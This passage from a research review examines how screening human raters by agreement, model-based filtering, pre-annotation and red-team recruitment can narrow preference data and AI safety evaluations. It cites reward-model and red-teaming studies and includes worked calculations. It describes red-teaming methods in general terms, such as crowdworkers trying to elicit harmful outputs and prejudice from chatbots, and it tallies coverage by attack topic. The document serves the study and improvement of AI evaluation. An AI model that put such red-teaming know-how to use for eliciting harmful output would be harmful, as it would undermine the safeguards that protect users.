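The best evidence in favour of such filtering comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs and worked in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, looked for its weak spots and repeated the process eight times. In the second stage, which involved no people, the team kept pairs whose labels matched the reward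 model's preferences and had language models relabel the rest. The team also compared labels with the preferences of a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. The final set contained about 26 million pairs.

A reward model trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In a trial on a smaller version of the data, the average after eight rounds was 72.2 without filtering and 79.0 with it. It rose to 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back. When models alone filtered the data, the average stayed at 74 to 75, so most of the improvement depended on human input.

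Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge samples of the filtered pairs. These judges agreed with 86% of the labels the team had kept and 92% of the labels it had reversed, so the filter was mostly correcting real errors. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were only 71% and 60%.

Even at 92% agreement, people would prefer the original label on about 80,000 of every million reversed pairs. An overall rate doesn't show whether these disagreements are concentrated on contested items. Liu and colleagues recorded how controversial each pair was, so they could report separate rates for contested and uncontested pairs. The results are also weaker evidence about overruling human raters than they seem, because the team assigned all pairs with original human labels to the first stage. The automatic filter in the second stage therefore worked on labels from other sources, such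 as language models.

### What two rounds of screening do to the votes

In the earlier example of a 31-item admission test, a group's share fell from 30% of applicants to about 18% after one test and 10% after two. Suppose that on contested items everyone in the group prefers one response and everyone else prefers the other. If a fraction q of raters belongs to the group and three randomly chosen raters vote, the group's choice wins when two or three of them are members:

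P(group's choice wins) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = q²(3 − 2q).

A reward model that fits these majority votes will put the group's choice behind by log((1 − P)/P).

| | Group's share of raters | Group's choice wins | Reward gap against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | 22% | 1.3 |
| One test | 18% | 8% | 2.4 |
| Two tests | 10% | 3% | 3.6 |

Majority voting alone reduces the group's influence from 30% to 22%, and the two tests cause the rest of the reduction. If the developer kept individual votes, the group's view would still account for 10% of the labels after the second test.

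The fall to 10% assumes that the same people take both tests, for example because the developer requalifies its raters for a new project. If new people applied instead, the group would again make up 30% of applicants and, with the same reference labels, 18% of those who pass. Its share would fall further only if the reference labels had changed. If the screened raters produce the new labels and the group matches 80% of those labels instead of 85%, its pass rate falls from 49% to 23%, and it makes up about 9% of the raters who pass.

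### Retraining on a model's chosen outputs

There is a mathematical theory of a closely related loop, in which people pick their favourites among a model's outputs and the next model trains on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assume that users see K outputs and choose each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. They prove that from one round t to the next, the average of e^r rises by at least

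((K − 1)/K) · Varₜ(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Varₜ(e^r) is the variance of e^r among the current outputs and r* is the highest reward available. The average therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, and the variance shrinks towards zero. When users choose among very many outputs, t rounds of this have the same effect as RLHF with a particular setting, so the loop does give people more of what they prefer.

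It also reduces variety. Suppose a model produces two kinds of response equally often, and users choose the first kind 60% of the time in a direct comparison. In the limit of many outputs, each round multiplies the odds of the first kind by 1.5. Its share rises to 60% after one round, 77% after three and 98% after ten, although users would still choose the second kind in 40% of direct comparisons.

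Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on small pictures in ten classes. In each round they kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images, favouring those that an automatic classifier recognised with high confidence, whatever their class. Some classes still gradually crowded out others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data failed to protect a model when some of the people choosing outputs were trying to mislead it.

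In Ferbach's theory, people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model produces. If training uses only chosen outputs, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and users come to prefer it. If each round includes enough reference data from outside the loop, the system settles on the same outcome wherever it starts. The drift is an assumption, though Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

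Agreement screening could have a similar effect without anyone changing their mind, because the developer replaces the people who choose. The theory also suggests a remedy, but it requires data from outside, and new labels from raters who passed the same test would not count as outside data.

### Which links have been measured

The evidence is good for the step from filtering to reward models, but researchers have only partly measured how a trained model affects the next set of references. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed, about as often as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. If a developer used these verdicts as references, a candidate who thought refusal was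 right would fail many of the items.

Stronger models don't necessarily make better references for contested items. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate how human raters would split. On items with high disagreement, models trained to reason towards a single verifiable answer beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons.

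No published study appears to have followed the whole loop, from screened raters through a reward model to the labels that screen the next raters. Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds but tracked benchmark scores, not which raters' views survived. Ferbach's image experiment used an automatic classifier to make the choices. A direct test would randomly assign applicants from one pool to two loops, one that screens for agreement and one that removes only people who demonstrably didn't read the items. Each loop would train its own reward model and use its labels to test the next applicants. After three or four rounds, a panel that had taken neither test could judge the contested items, and researchers could compare the panel's split with the two reward models' predictions.

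## What happens when raters must match the model?

Some dataset builders now screen human raters by comparing their labels with a language model's. Raters on a large project often have few items in common, so they are hard to compare with each other, but a model can label every item, so every rater can be scored against it. However, developers also rely on raters to check models. If people have to match a model to stay on a project, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

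### How Auto-Features screened its raters

One recent case is a collection of British car advertisements described in *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026). The raters, mostly master's students, saw a phrase from an advert and a list of about 16 features from the manufacturer's catalogue for that car, and selected every feature the phrase referred to.

The team first checked whether a model could do this work. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash relabelled 1,301 of the students' records, and Cohen's kappa between the model and the students was 0.682. Kappa between two students was 0.641 on 108 tasks that more than one student had done. These figures come from different samples and their margins of error overlap, so Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human rater.

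The team had tuned the model's instructions on the same 1,301 records, which could have raised its score. The effect was probably small, since kappa was 0.687 on the full set of 5,440 records, most of which were not used for tuning.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes. If errors are independent, two people who are each right on 80% of yes/no items agree on 68% of them, while a model that is right on 90% agrees with each person on 74%. But a model that repeats common human mistakes can produce the same pattern. In this project, the team examined 60 disagreements between the human labels and a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, and traced about a third to errors in the human labels, often a feature that a student had failed to select.

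Ventirozos and colleagues then scored 44 rater accounts against Gemini and, where possible, against other raters. They had preregistered a rule to flag an account only if it did poorly on both comparisons. They flagged none, because the human comparison had too little data, with only 118 pairs of answers from 40 accounts, or about six pairs per account. The team went beyond the rule and removed two accounts that did badly against the model alone. One was a pilot session with six records and a kappa of 0.03, and the other was a rater's account with 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. The team replaced all 30 records with the model's answers. Kappa between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement between people stayed the same.

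The removals look justified. The team reviewed every affected record by hand and concluded that the raters had misread the task. Both habitually selected unrelated features together, for example linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The 30 records were only 0.6% of the total. The rise in kappa doesn't help justify the removals, though, because removing the people who agree least with a model will nearly always raise the average, whoever is right.

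The same procedure would be riskier on contested items. Suppose three of ten people find a joke offensive and the model labels it harmless. If the developer replaces those three answers with the model's, a seven-to-three split becomes ten to none. Manual review gives less protection here, because no catalogue can settle whether the three misread the joke, and a reviewer who finds it harmless may assume they misunderstood it. A review of low scorers also misses raters who score well because they share the model's errors.

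The team's original rule would give some protection to raters who disagree with the model but often agree with one another, because they would not do poorly on both comparisons. To apply it, a developer has to pay to have more items rated by at least two people.

### How screening can raise a model's score

Raters A and B from the earlier example are right on 90% and 85% of items. The reference is now a model that is right on 85% of items. A agrees with the model on 78% of items, while B, who shares many of the model's errors, agrees with it on 90%. If a developer employs equal numbers of raters like A and raters like B and requires 85% agreement with the model, only those like B remain.

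| | No screening | Only B raters kept | A's answers replaced by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the model | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Average accuracy of the "human" labels | 87.5% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the model | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Screening raises measured agreement between raters and the model by six points, although the model has not changed and the remaining raters are less accurate on average. If the developer then fills the gaps as the Auto-Features team did, agreement reaches 95%, because half of the supposedly human labels are the model's own.

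Screening can also work as intended. If the raters who fail are guessing at yes/no items instead of making A's independent errors, average agreement rises from 70% to 90% and average accuracy from 67.5% to 85%. The developer sees agreement rise in both cases. To learn how accuracy changed, it needs a sample of items whose answers it has established without using the model or the raters who passed.

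In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on survey methods for machine learning, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn that evaluating synthetic data becomes circular if humans are removed. In the calculation above, the evaluation becomes partly circular even though people still do the rating.

Auto-Features also suggests how much the source of the labels can matter. The team trained a small model only on Gemini's labels and measured its F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The model scored 68.4% on adverts that Gemini had labelled and 55.2% on adverts that people had labelled. Not all of this 13-point gap comes from the source of the labels, because the adverts were different and the human labels contained errors. The team kept every advert with replaced records out of the human-labelled test set,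 so Gemini's answers could not enter it that way.

### What suggested labels do to human answers

A developer can also raise agreement without removing anyone by showing raters the model's answer before they give their own. This practice, known as pre-annotation, is meant to save time, but people may accept an answer they would not have chosen themselves.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this on 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked the themes in each, such as vaccine hesitancy or the cost of housing. Five people labelled each excerpt. Control groups saw no suggested labels, and the other groups saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Depending on the group, these appeared as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

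Workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers treated these workers' majority vote as the correct answer, the models' measured performance also rose significantly, although the models' labels had not changed.

The suggestions did not make people faster, but made them more confident in their answers. Workers failed about 12% of the questions that tested basic understanding, with no significant difference between the groups, so a developer who relied on such questions would not have noticed the shift. The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse, since several themes can plausibly fit one excerpt and a suggestion may remind someone of a theme they overlooked. But labels made this way are not an independent test of the model that suggested them.

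Raters' mistakes are easier to identify on a task with known answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them all and put errors into some. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

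A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Requiring people to type in the right figure made them less likely to report an error.

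Beck and colleagues scored each participant on seven tables, and the supposed AI suggested a wrong figure for four of them. A rater who accepted every suggestion would agree with the AI 100% of the time but be right on only 43% of the tables. A perfect rater would agree with it only 43% of the time, so screening raters by a minimum rate of agreement would remove the best ones first. The researchers deliberately set the error rate unusually high, but screening can have the same effect on any group of items that a model usually gets wrong.

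A smaller trial found less sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz et al., 2025), two people reviewed DeepSeek-V3's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 Polish texts and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. In a trial without the model's labels, agreement was only slightly lower but the work took about 50% longer, so the team kept showing raters the labels for another 160 texts.

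The blind result is mildly reassuring and the raters did save time, but two raters are too few for a firm conclusion, and both had already seen the model's labels in the first round. Their agreement is also a poor benchmark when both start from the same suggestions, because they may leave the same mistakes uncorrected. Beck and colleagues make this point about earlier studies that used agreement between raters as evidence that pre-annotation produces good data.

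### Checking raters' explanations in PrivacyAlign

A developer can use a model to look for careless raters without requiring raters to match its verdicts. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 599 people on messages that AI agents had drafted for their users. Each person compared two drafts, marked whether either one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better draft and explained the choice in writing.

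An LLM judge then rated how specific each explanation was and flagged weak ones. The team manually reviewed the people with a high share of flagged explanations, and removed those whose work it found to be poor, along with all their judgments. Under this procedure, someone with unusual views on privacy can stay if they give reasons. Agreement filters tend to miss a careless person who always picks the most common answer, but this procedure requires that person to write something specific about each case.

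The procedure has its own weaknesses. An LLM judge may favour fluent writers or rate an unfamiliar argument as vague, and a careless rater can paste in an explanation from a chatbot. Manual review can clear a good rater the judge has flagged, but it doesn't cover careless raters the judge has missed.

Tamber and colleagues also guarded against anchoring by having raters submit their own judgment and explanation before seeing an AI-written summary of the information in each draft. The summary listed what appeared in only one of the two drafts but did not judge whether it belonged there. Raters could then revise their answers. A developer who stores both the original and revised answers can measure how much such a summary changes raters' answers.

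Raters still disagreed often in the final data. Two raters of the same pair preferred the same draft 78% of the time (kappa 0.606), and they also agreed 78% of the time on whether a draft leaked information (kappa 0.558). They agreed on omissions 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.120, which the researchers attribute largely to the rarity of that label.

However, models had already influenced which cases people saw. Three language models screened the drafts, and a pair reached the human raters only if all three flagged a leak in at least one draft and at least two rated the same draft as better. The dataset therefore contains few cases where a person might see a leak that the models missed. Removing such cases can narrow an evaluation much as removing the people who would have objected to them can.

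### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A developer can instead ask whether the model matches people well enough to do their work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The test then sets aside one person at a time and compares that person's labels and the model's labels with those of the remaining people.

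On each item, the person's score is the share of the other raters who gave the same answer, and the model gets a score in the same way. Let ρ_m be the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins against that person if

ρ_m > ρ_h − ε

by a statistically significant margin, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. If the model wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the model instead of human raters.

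Suppose the model and one person differ on 20 of 100 items. The other raters agree with the model on 12 of these, with the person on three, and split evenly on five. Then ρ_m is 0.97 and ρ_h is 0.88, so the model scores higher even without an allowance. Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

The test assumes that correct labels are unavailable and that the other raters' answers can stand in for them. This works if their errors are mostly independent. In the earlier example of three raters, X is always right and Y and Z are wrong on the same 20% of items. Suppose a model makes the same errors as Y and Z. With 100 items and an ε of 0.1, the model beats X because it always agrees with Y and Z, while X disagrees with them on 20 items. It ties with Y and Z on every item, which is enough to count as a win against each,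 so it passes by winning all three comparisons. If all three raters were like X, the same model would do worse than each of them on 20 items and lose every comparison. A developer who has already screened raters by agreement with the model is therefore more likely to have a panel on which the model passes.

A model can also pass the test by ignoring a minority of raters. If seven of ten people consistently call a set of jokes harmless and three call them offensive, a model that labels them all harmless wins against all ten. Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a variant of the test that accounts for minority opinions on subjective tasks, and another that compares the model with a single expert.

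The standard version suits work with a clear scoring guide. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a French classroom experiment, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) wanted to use GPT-4o to score pupils' science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. They first had people score about 10% of the data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the people and 0.752 when the researchers added GPT-4o, which won against every rater. On questions like these, other people's scores are a fairly good substitute for the correct ones.

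*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks that agreement does not fall by more than an acceptable amount. Language models passed in about half of the trials on real data, and the results depended mainly on the task. The test measures whether a model preserves what human raters have in common, so errors the model shares with the raters still count in its favour.

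## How are red-teamers chosen, and what can a like-minded team miss?

Raters judge the responses a developer shows them, but red-teamers also decide what to test. When a developer screens out a rater with unusual views, the items stay in the dataset for someone else to label later, but if it never recruits a red-teamer who would have thought of a particular problem, that problem may never be recorded.

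### Who does the work

OpenAI at first relied mainly on its own staff. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. It later invited specialists from many fields to apply to its *Red Teaming Network*. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the right team depends on the system. OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

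*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early Anthropic project that used crowdworkers. In it, 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, made 38,961 attempts to get a model to behave badly. Public events are another source of red-teamers. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, uses data from a three-day contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, where participants tested eight models.

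Recruitment can also be much less formal. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including company staff, outsourced testers, university researchers and engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job. More than half had under a year of experience. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and one company recruited especially aggressive users of its products.

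Much less is public about which red-teamers stay. Anthropic's crowdworkers could take on more tasks whenever they liked, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each on average, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some of them filled in the same template over and over. One person interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that men who disliked checking pornographic output had moved to other work or left, and that managers replaced them with women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

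### What Anthropic counted as a successful attack

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left the word "harmful" undefined. At each turn of a conversation, the red-teamer saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

Three reviewers later rated the success of 1,000 of these attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original red-teamer was low. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Counting only unanimous successes would have excluded many attacks that at least one person considered successful.

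The researchers also trained a harmlessness model on the red-teamers' choices between responses. They used models of this kind both to make Anthropic's assistants safer and to score the attacks on them. By this score, larger assistants trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones, though the red-teamers' own ratings showed no clear difference by size. The score may have detected a real improvement that a five-point self-rating was too crude to show. But the researchers had trained the assistants to do well on such a score, so a harm that the red-teamers rarely raised would have had little influence on either the training or the measurement.

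The crowd's work had some known gaps. The models were trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful programs. Anthropic's staff also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data.

### Where agreement can enter

A developer's own idea of harm could affect which red-teamers it invites, which findings it counts and whom it hires again. The evidence is strongest for its effect on which findings count.

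None of the accounts above describes a developer inviting people because they share its idea of harm, so the claim that this happens is an inference. Ahmad and colleagues do report that OpenAI's internal teams usually choose the initial areas to test, because they know the model and have seen its early results. The company then looks for people suited to those areas. The team is therefore less likely to include an expert on a harm that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, although outside experts can add to the list once they start. The same concern applies to outside evaluators whom a developer appoints.

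Developers check findings against existing standards, some much stricter than others. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed worked on a four-person team at a social media company, where each member monitored an assigned list of keywords and the team's discussions stayed within those lists. Another interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. If the test is whether a listed term appears, a harmful reply that contains none of them does not count as a finding.

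OpenAI's procedure is more open to findings outside its existing policies. After a round of red-teaming, its staff work out which examples an existing policy covers. If none applies, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. But the company makes the decision, and Ahmad and colleagues don't report how often it accepts findings outside its policies.

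Some findings then become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took red-teamers' prompts on selected topics, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote requests that broke the policy. These tests would miss a finding on another topic, or one that the classifier doesn't recognise.

None of these accounts reports that developers rehire the red-teamers with the most confirmed findings, so this is also an inference. Ganguli and colleagues did estimate each red-teamer's effectiveness from the harmlessness scores, but they used the estimates to check their statistics, not to choose staff. A developer that hired on such a ranking would favour people who find problems its scoring model can already detect.

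In the interviews in China, testers described a different kind of pressure. One said that on the fifth day of a project, his boss hinted that the defending team should win to avoid trouble later. Another said that leaders angrily ordered an end to the attacks after his team gained access to a weather system's sensors. These testers faced pressure for finding real flaws, whether or not anyone disagreed with them about what counts as harm.

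### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose that each of five red-teamers has a probability of 0.3 of finding a given flaw. If they work independently and don't think alike, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83.

If all five red-teamers think in exactly the same way, either all of them find the flaw or none does. The team's chance of finding it is then 0.30, the same as one red-teamer's.

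Most teams are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all flaws are of a kind the team knows. Each member independently finds 60% of these and none of the others, so each still finds 30% of all flaws.

| Team | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Five independent testers | 83% |
| Ten independent testers | 97% |
| Five testers with the same blind spot | 49% |
| Ten testers with the same blind spot | 50% |
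| Five testers with the same blind spot and one outsider who finds 10% of either kind | 55% |

Doubling the like-minded team barely raises coverage, because its members have already found nearly everything they can. The outsider is only a third as productive as the others but raises coverage by five percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for a sixth like-minded tester. A developer that ranked candidates by number of findings would hire the like-minded tester.

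A developer could find more flaws by choosing testers whose findings overlap less than independent findings would. Three testers who each find 30% of the flaws cover 90% together if they never find the same one, compared with 66% if their findings are independent. One way to reduce overlap is to give testers different things to look for.

### How STAR spread its red-teamers out

Weidinger and colleagues did this with a program that wrote separate instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified which rule from the developer's content policy the red-teamer should get the chatbot to break, how persistent to be, and the type of use, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The red-teamer chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations this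 way. They were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

The instructions spread the attacks fairly evenly over the target groups, except for a few groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This let the researchers see that the model's failures on combinations of race and gender did not follow from its failures on race and gender separately. A team that tested only one characteristic at a time would have missed this.

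To compare their coverage with that of other projects, the researchers sorted conversations from STAR, Anthropic's crowd and the DEF CON contest into 20 topics. They added conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged as undesirable. The shares below come from the counts that they report for five of the topics:

| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
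| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Each red team concentrated on something different, but none spent much effort on advice, the topic that users flagged most. The table suggests that red teams can differ widely from each other and still neglect the same topic. It doesn't prove that they missed serious dangers, because users may flag an answer for being useless, STAR's red-teamers could not upload files, and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting.

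### What happened when raters belonged to the target group

STAR's other main idea was to match raters to the attacks they judged. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers normally chose raters from the group the red-teamer had targeted. For medical and public-information rules, they chose medical professionals and fact-checkers. Two raters judged on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained why. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, whereas Nvidia's rule for HelpSteer2 would have kept the scores closest together. In all, 286 people worked as raters or arbitrators.

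The researchers also gave some conversations to raters from outside the target group. Members of the group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%, so the gap is probably six or seven points rather than 15. For hate speech alone, members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in about 41%, a significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so these figures mostly compare ratings of different conversations.

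The written explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders appeared more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel of only members could therefore miss some problems too.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people targeted by hate speech are the more legitimate judges of it. That argument is about whose view should count, and the higher rate of violations doesn't by itself show that members were more accurate. Arbitrators often discussed what a rule meant, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype, but everyone was still judging whether the chatbot had broken one of the developer's rules, so a harm that no rule covered would not have counted, however many raters recognised it.

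### Red-teaming by people whom a stereotype targets

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as less able than those from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot to express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 unclear and 16 unsuccessful.

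Much of what the participants found was subtle. In 35 cases they marked a response as harmful because it assumed that regional universities are inferior, and in 27 because it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. A filter for insults would probably miss most of these. Some of these labels are debatable, since a frank description of the job market may be useful to a graduate. Participants found it hard to decide whether a response was harmful or just an unpleasant fact.

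The participants believed that outsiders would have missed such harms, and several drew on their own experiences to decide what to ask. But the study had no outsiders for comparison, and participants judged their own success. Recruitment could also have affected the results, because the researchers asked applicants to describe past discomfort with the stereotype, and 18 of the 20 selected said it made them at least somewhat uncomfortable. Recruiting this way makes sense when the aim is to use lived experience, but it leaves out most of the graduates who don't mind the stereotype and might have judged the same responses harmless.

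The task sharply increased participants' distress, as measured by questionnaires before and after it. The effect size (Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 1.08. Negative emotions rose by almost as much (0.996). Participants also expected more prejudice from others (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that personal achievement was out of reach.

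The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of this came from the prejudice and how much from the demands of the task. The researchers had also excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma and offered a meditation break and counselling, so a developer that took fewer precautions might see worse effects. But 14 participants wanted more time, and many took pride in helping to make AI safer for people like themselves.

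If people leave a red team because the material hurts them, those who remain for the next project may be the ones it affects least. Kim and colleagues held only one session with each person, so they couldn't observe whether this happens.

### Expertise, mistakes and methods

For some dangers, a developer needs specialists more than a varied team. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers could tell if a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because judging the output of a more capable model takes more knowledge. People from many different backgrounds may all miss a flaw that only a chemist would recognise. Testing candidates on established chemistry is a reasonable way to choose such specialists, for the same reasons that agreement with well-checked labels is a fair test on factual questions.

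Experts in a subject may still know little about how people use a product. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they received them from a chatbot.

Developers also have to reject some findings. Anthropic's crowd made 916 attempts to get personal information out of the models. The researchers checked some of the results by hand and found that addresses that looked like leaks were apparently invented. A developer that accepted every report would have recorded privacy violations that never happened. The check was useful because the researchers looked for evidence outside the model. A classifier would have been less informative, because an invented address looks much like a real one.

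A demographically varied team may not use varied methods. In STAR, half of the attacks on a group came from its own members and half from outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. When the researchers counted any broken rule, the figures were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Group membership affected how people judged hate speech more than how well they elicited it. Members and outsiders could still have found different kinds of flaws, even with similar success rates.

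Shared instructions can make a team's methods more alike, whatever its members' backgrounds. Most of the Korean participants kept the researchers' example prompts open while they worked, and many reused a successful prompt, changing only the details. The examples helped beginners, but they also gave the 20 participants the same few starting ideas.

Knowing a model well can help red-teamers find flaws, but it can also narrow their search. Anthropic's staff found a class of attacks that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed, perhaps because the staff knew the model better. However, one tester told Ren and colleagues that co-workers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws along the same lines and became less creative. A developer can lower this risk by having some red-teamers start without a briefing from the people who built the model.

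## Can careless raters be removed without removing dissent?

Agreement filters often confuse careless raters with dissenters because both give answers that differ from other people's. A developer can instead look for direct evidence that someone did not do the task, but the right evidence depends on how careless people behave, because a check that catches one habit can miss another. *Balancing Quality and Variation*, by Fleisig and colleagues, cites Rothwell and colleagues, who describe careless raters as repeating a pattern to finish quickly, and Raykar and Yu, who describe them as answering at random.

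### Checks that don't compare raters with each other

| Check | What it detects | Main cost | Whom it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with checkable answers | Random or fixed answers, misunderstanding | Staff must verify the answers | Careful people who lack one piece of knowledge |
| Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain answer | Not reading | A few seconds per check | Careful people who slip |
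| Repeated items | Random answers | Extra labels, often 5% or more | People who are undecided or change their mind |
| Review of written reasons | Vague or irrelevant reasons | Time to write and review them | People who write less fluently |
| Fixed patterns and working speed | One label throughout, implausibly fast work | Almost none | Quick people with firm views |

Gold questions work best if they include clear cases of every label. Suppose a test has five plainly safe and five plainly unsafe chatbot replies, and raters must get at least nine right. Someone who always clicks "safe" gets five right and fails. Someone who clicks at random passes about 1% of the time, while a rater with a 98% chance of getting each item right passes about 98% of the time. Because the test includes no contested replies, raters can disagree about those and still pass.

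One failed attention check is weak evidence that a rater is careless. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Gadiraju and colleagues showing that genuine raters sometimes fail them for innocent reasons. If a careful person fails each check 5% of the time, they have a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten checks, but only about a 1% chance of failing three or more.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, by Fleisig and colleagues, lists further checks that don't rely on agreement between raters, including the correlation between similar labels. Someone who marks a comment as a violent threat but not as hostile may not have read it. The list also includes briefing or training raters, which can prevent mistakes without removing anyone. Kraus and Kroll attribute some disagreement to unclear guidelines and to errors by the people who run the project, which removing raters doesn't fix.

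### Do raters agree with themselves?

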